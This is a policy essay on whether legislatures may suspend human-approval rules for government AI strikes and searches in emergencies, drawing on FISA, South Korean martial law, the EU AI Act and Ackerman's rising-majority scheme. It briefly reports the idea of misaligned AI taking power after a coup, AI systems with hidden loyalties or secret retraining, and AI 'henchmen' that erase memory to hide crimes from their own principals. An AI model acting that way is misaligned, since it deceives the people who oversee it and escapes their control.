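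Replacing soldiers with software also makes loyalty easier to change. A leader who wants ten thousand soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that some will refuse, but if ten thousand weapons run copies of one model, a single update can change them all. A single update can also fix a fault in every copy.

The report recommends that developers write rules against using their AI for a coup, and that independent auditors look for hidden loyalties. It also recommends that governments not let their AI serve partisan interests, that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, and that no single person direct too many of their AI systems. Buying from several suppliers makes it harder for one person to corrupt every system at once, but, as the policy in NSPM-11 illustrates, it also lets the government punish a supplier whose systems refuse too much. A statute that imposed the same approval rule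 on all suppliers would keep the benefit and remove the pressure on suppliers to make their systems refuse less.

In *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the report, one commenter argues that a coup attempt by humans would make it much easier for misaligned AI systems to take power themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to control it. If that is right, a president has a selfish reason to keep human approvers, since the people who can refuse him can also help him stop a system that no longer follows his orders.

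### Obeying an emergency law

Law-following AI resists an executive that bypasses the law, but its main weakness in a crisis is that it offers no protection when a legislature suspends the check by a valid vote. A system that followed FISA as Congress wrote it would have refused to take part in Stellar Wind in 2001, but it would have carried out the warrantless surveillance that Congress authorized in 2008.

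Martial law in South Korea shows which orders a law-following AI system might obey in a crisis and which it might refuse. The country's constitution allows special measures under martial law that affect warrants, speech, the press, assembly and the powers of the executive and the courts. It does not mention the powers of parliament. On the night of Yoon's declaration, a law-following system might therefore have censored newspapers but refused to clear the parliament building. It would also have had to decide whether the declaration was valid, and the Constitutional Court took four months to rule that it was not.

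Someone needs the authority to tell the system what the law is. If the executive's own lawyers have that authority, the system will accept their reinterpretations, and John Yoo's secret opinion would have been enough to start Stellar Wind. A safer arrangement would have the system follow the existing rule until a published statute or a court decision changes it. Secret legal opinions would then not change the system's behavior, but a general permit or an exemption written into the statute still would.

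When an emergency law expired, a law-following system would start refusing unapproved actions again that same day, whereas human officials might keep using the emergency power out of habit or because their careers had come to depend on it. This would raise *b* in the removal-and-restoration model, as long as the suspension had an end date and the legislature did not extend it.

A country would have to put an approval rule in its constitution to protect it from emergency legislation, because a later statute can repeal an earlier one. Even a constitution can change in a crisis, and *Emergency Unamendability*, by Albert and Roznai, examines clauses that forbid amendments until an emergency is over. Spain, for example, bars its government from starting an amendment in wartime or during a declared emergency. Albert and Roznai recall that Bush's approval rating reached 90 percent after the September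 2001 attacks, and a leader that popular might have been able to change a great deal. But they note that such clauses stop a country from adapting its constitution to the danger it faces.

### Faster approvals and hidden software

AI weakens the claim that approval takes too long. Much of the delay under FISA came from paperwork. A language model could draft that paperwork in minutes for a judge on call. In combat, an officer could use a screen to approve a strike within seconds.

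An approval that takes seconds may involve little thought, however. An officer who spends 30 seconds on each request can decide 960 in an eight-hour shift, while one who spends ten minutes can decide 48. Twenty officers working at the slower pace could handle the same 960 requests, so adding staff can make up for much of the time that careful approval takes. The officers also need information from a source other than the AI system requesting approval, or they will only be approving its summary. A few tasks, such as shooting down an incoming missile, leave no time for case-by-case approval, so commanders have to approve them in advance as a narrow class.

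AI also makes it harder to test the claim that a rival has dropped its own approvals. American satellites could eventually count Soviet missile launchers, but a drone that waits for approval looks the same as one that does not. Fast reactions would not prove the claim, because the rival may have quick approvers or may have approved a class of targets in advance. An inspector who read the software could not be sure that the rival would still be using it later that day. A false belief about a rival's AI could therefore last longer than belief in the missile gap did. The rival might encourage it to look dangerous, as Khrushchev did with his missiles.

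### The European Union's 24-hour rule

Some laws relax a check in an emergency without removing it. The EU's AI Act does this for real-time remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance as they pass, usually by their faces. Police may use it in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted child or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. Each use normally needs prior approval from a court or an independent authority. But Article 5, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lets police start without approval in a justified case of urgency if they apply for it within 24 hours.

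The European Commission's *Recital 35*, which explains the rule, lets police use the system before getting approval only when getting it first is effectively impossible. The police must keep the use to the minimum necessary and explain why they could not apply sooner. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They may not use a match alone to justify a decision that harms someone's legal position.

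Like FISA's emergency window, this lets the police act in time but gives them little to gain from starting without a good reason. The EU rule sets a deadline for requesting approval but none for the decision, so the system could keep running while the authority decides, unless national law is stricter. The rule is also narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that it applies only to real-time remote identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) contrasts this with identification from recordings, which the ban does not cover, so police who film a crowd and run the search the next day face looser rules.

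The bigger gap is the exemption for national security. Under a recital reproduced by DATUREX, a system sold for police work falls outside the act when a government uses it for national security, whether or not the system has been modified. The act could therefore require a judge's approval to use cameras and software in a kidnapping case but not to use the same ones in a hunt for foreign agents. National law and human rights treaties would still apply. But in a crisis that the government blames on a rival, it could label nearly every search a national security matter, and the 24-hour rule would then cover few of them.

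Even without the exemption, a window like this suits only acts that the government can mostly undo, such as a face match that police can delete the next day. A court that rejects a missile strike afterwards cannot undo the deaths.

### Rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman's proposal in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) makes a suspension harder to continue the longer it lasts. The president could act alone for a week or two after an attack. An ordinary majority in the legislature could then extend the emergency for two months. The next two months would require 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every further extension 80 percent. After six months, 21 of the 100 US senators could end it by refusing an extension. Minority parties would also get special access to information about how the government was using its powers.

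Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, object that hundreds of days is not a short time, and that politicians would declare emergencies after small attacks for fear of looking weak. They also find it unclear what the government could do in a declared emergency. Ackerman writes mainly about detention, but they read his follow-up essay, *This Is Not a War*, as leaving room for many other counterterrorism measures.

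If attacks came every five years, six-month emergencies would take up only 10 percent of the time, though Tribe and Gudridge also worry that the share would be very large. A check in force 90 percent of the time does better than any row in the model's table. Their stronger objection is that fighting terrorism may require narrow powers held constantly, whereas Ackerman's scheme grants sweeping powers for a short time. This objection applies even more to a rival's AI, which might remain a threat for decades.

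France gives a rough idea of how rising majorities might work. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, it declared a 12-day state of emergency, which parliament then extended six times over nearly two years. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6. In May 2016 it approved another by 46 to 20, a 70 percent majority, but Ackerman's rule would have required 80 percent by then. Under that rule, the emergency would have ended that month, although the attack in Nice in July would have allowed a new one.

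Most of the Assembly's 577 members were absent for the May vote, so it also matters how a legislature counts absent members. In March 1933 the German parliament voted 444 to 94, or 83 percent, to give Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws. The government had jailed many opposition members or driven them into hiding. The 444 votes were 69 percent of all 647 seats, too few for Ackerman's two highest thresholds. A rule that counts absent members as votes against is safer, because arresting opponents would not help the government reach the threshold.

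### A 180-day scenario

Suppose a republic requires an officer to approve each AI strike and a judge to approve each AI search of citizens' messages. On day 1, hackers shut down part of the electricity grid and several hospital patients die. The government announces that a rival's AI systems attacked without human approval. It asks to suspend both rules so that its own AI systems can search messages for accomplices and strike back at once. No further attack follows, and on day 180 investigators still disagree about who was responsible. In the legislature, 90 percent of members support the suspension on day 5, 65 percent on day 60, 62 percent on day 120 and 55 percent on day 180.

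| Design | Day 1 | Day 60 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency power that the executive can renew | both rules suspended | suspended | suspended |
| Renewal by ordinary majority | in force until the vote on day 5 | suspended | suspended |
| Ackerman's rising majorities | suspended pending a vote | suspended | in force again since day 120 |
| 24-hour window, searches only | urgent searches start, with a request by day 2 | a judge decides each case | a judge decides each case |
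| National security exemption | no approval needed | no approval needed | no approval needed |
| Law-following model | refuses unapproved acts unless a law allows them | follows the suspension, if there is one | follows the law then in force |
| Supplier's contract | limits apply | the government may have changed suppliers | limits probably gone |
| Split keys with independent holders | holders decide each case | the same, unless a new law replaces them | the same, unless a new law replaces them |

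Ordinary majorities keep the rules suspended for about 175 days and would go on renewing the suspension after day 180. Under Ackerman's design, the emergency and the suspension end on day 120 because a 62 percent majority falls short of the required 70 percent. If another attack came on day 150, the government could declare a new emergency with an ordinary majority. Drafters could prevent that by keeping the higher threshold for any emergency blamed on the same rival within, say, two years.

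Ackerman's rule also requires an actual attack, so a government could not start an emergency just by announcing that a rival was fielding unrestricted systems. This protects against claims that outsiders can't verify, but a government with good evidence of a coming attack would not get emergency powers until people had died.

The law-following model helps most when combined with another design. *Law-Following AI* notes that AI henchmen might have erasable memory and hide their crimes even from the people they serve. Under Ackerman's rule, officials using such systems could keep searching messages after day 120 with little risk of discovery. A law-following model would refuse to run those searches. Split keys add protection against a secretly retrained model, because the model could not produce the approvals alone.

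The government's argument is also much weaker for warrants than for defending the grid, because the rival's freedom from approvals does not make a warrant any slower to get. Speed matters more for the grid, but the legislature could let AI systems block hostile traffic automatically and still require an officer to approve any strike abroad. Retaliation can usually wait a few minutes, especially when nobody is certain who attacked.

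### The case for allowing suspension

No drafter can foresee every danger, as Schmitt argued. An attack might kill or cut off the people whose approval the system needs, and a system that then refused to defend a city would be following the rule with terrible consequences. Backup approvers and narrow advance approvals would cover the cases that drafters can imagine, and a lawful way to suspend the rule would cover some of the others.

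If nobody may lawfully suspend a rule, officials also have a reason to break it in secret. The secret American programmes of the Cold War lasted far longer than the famous wartime restrictions. A public suspension with an end date at least lets people know which protections they have lost and demand them back.

Suspension also has a democratic justification. If a model refused to follow a validly enacted law because its developers disapproved of it, a private company would be overruling an elected legislature. The company might have better judgment in a particular crisis, but voters cannot remove its executives. A constitutional limit has a stronger claim to override the legislature because the public had some part in adopting it.

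Tribe and Gudridge would reply that ordinary constitutional law can handle emergencies, and that setting it aside discards what courts have learned from past abuses. Their point is strongest for powers a government could use to stay in office and prevent the check from being restored. The law could therefore let legislators suspend an approval rule for strikes on an invading army, with a larger majority required for each extension, but prohibit without exception the use of government AI to arrest legislators, close courts or interfere with elections.

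Such a prohibition would have to protect people based on the office they hold, with no exception for alleged ties to a foreign power. Yoon accused his opponents of sympathizing with North Korea on the night he sent soldiers to parliament, and a government that wanted to use AI against its legislature would probably make the same kind of claim.
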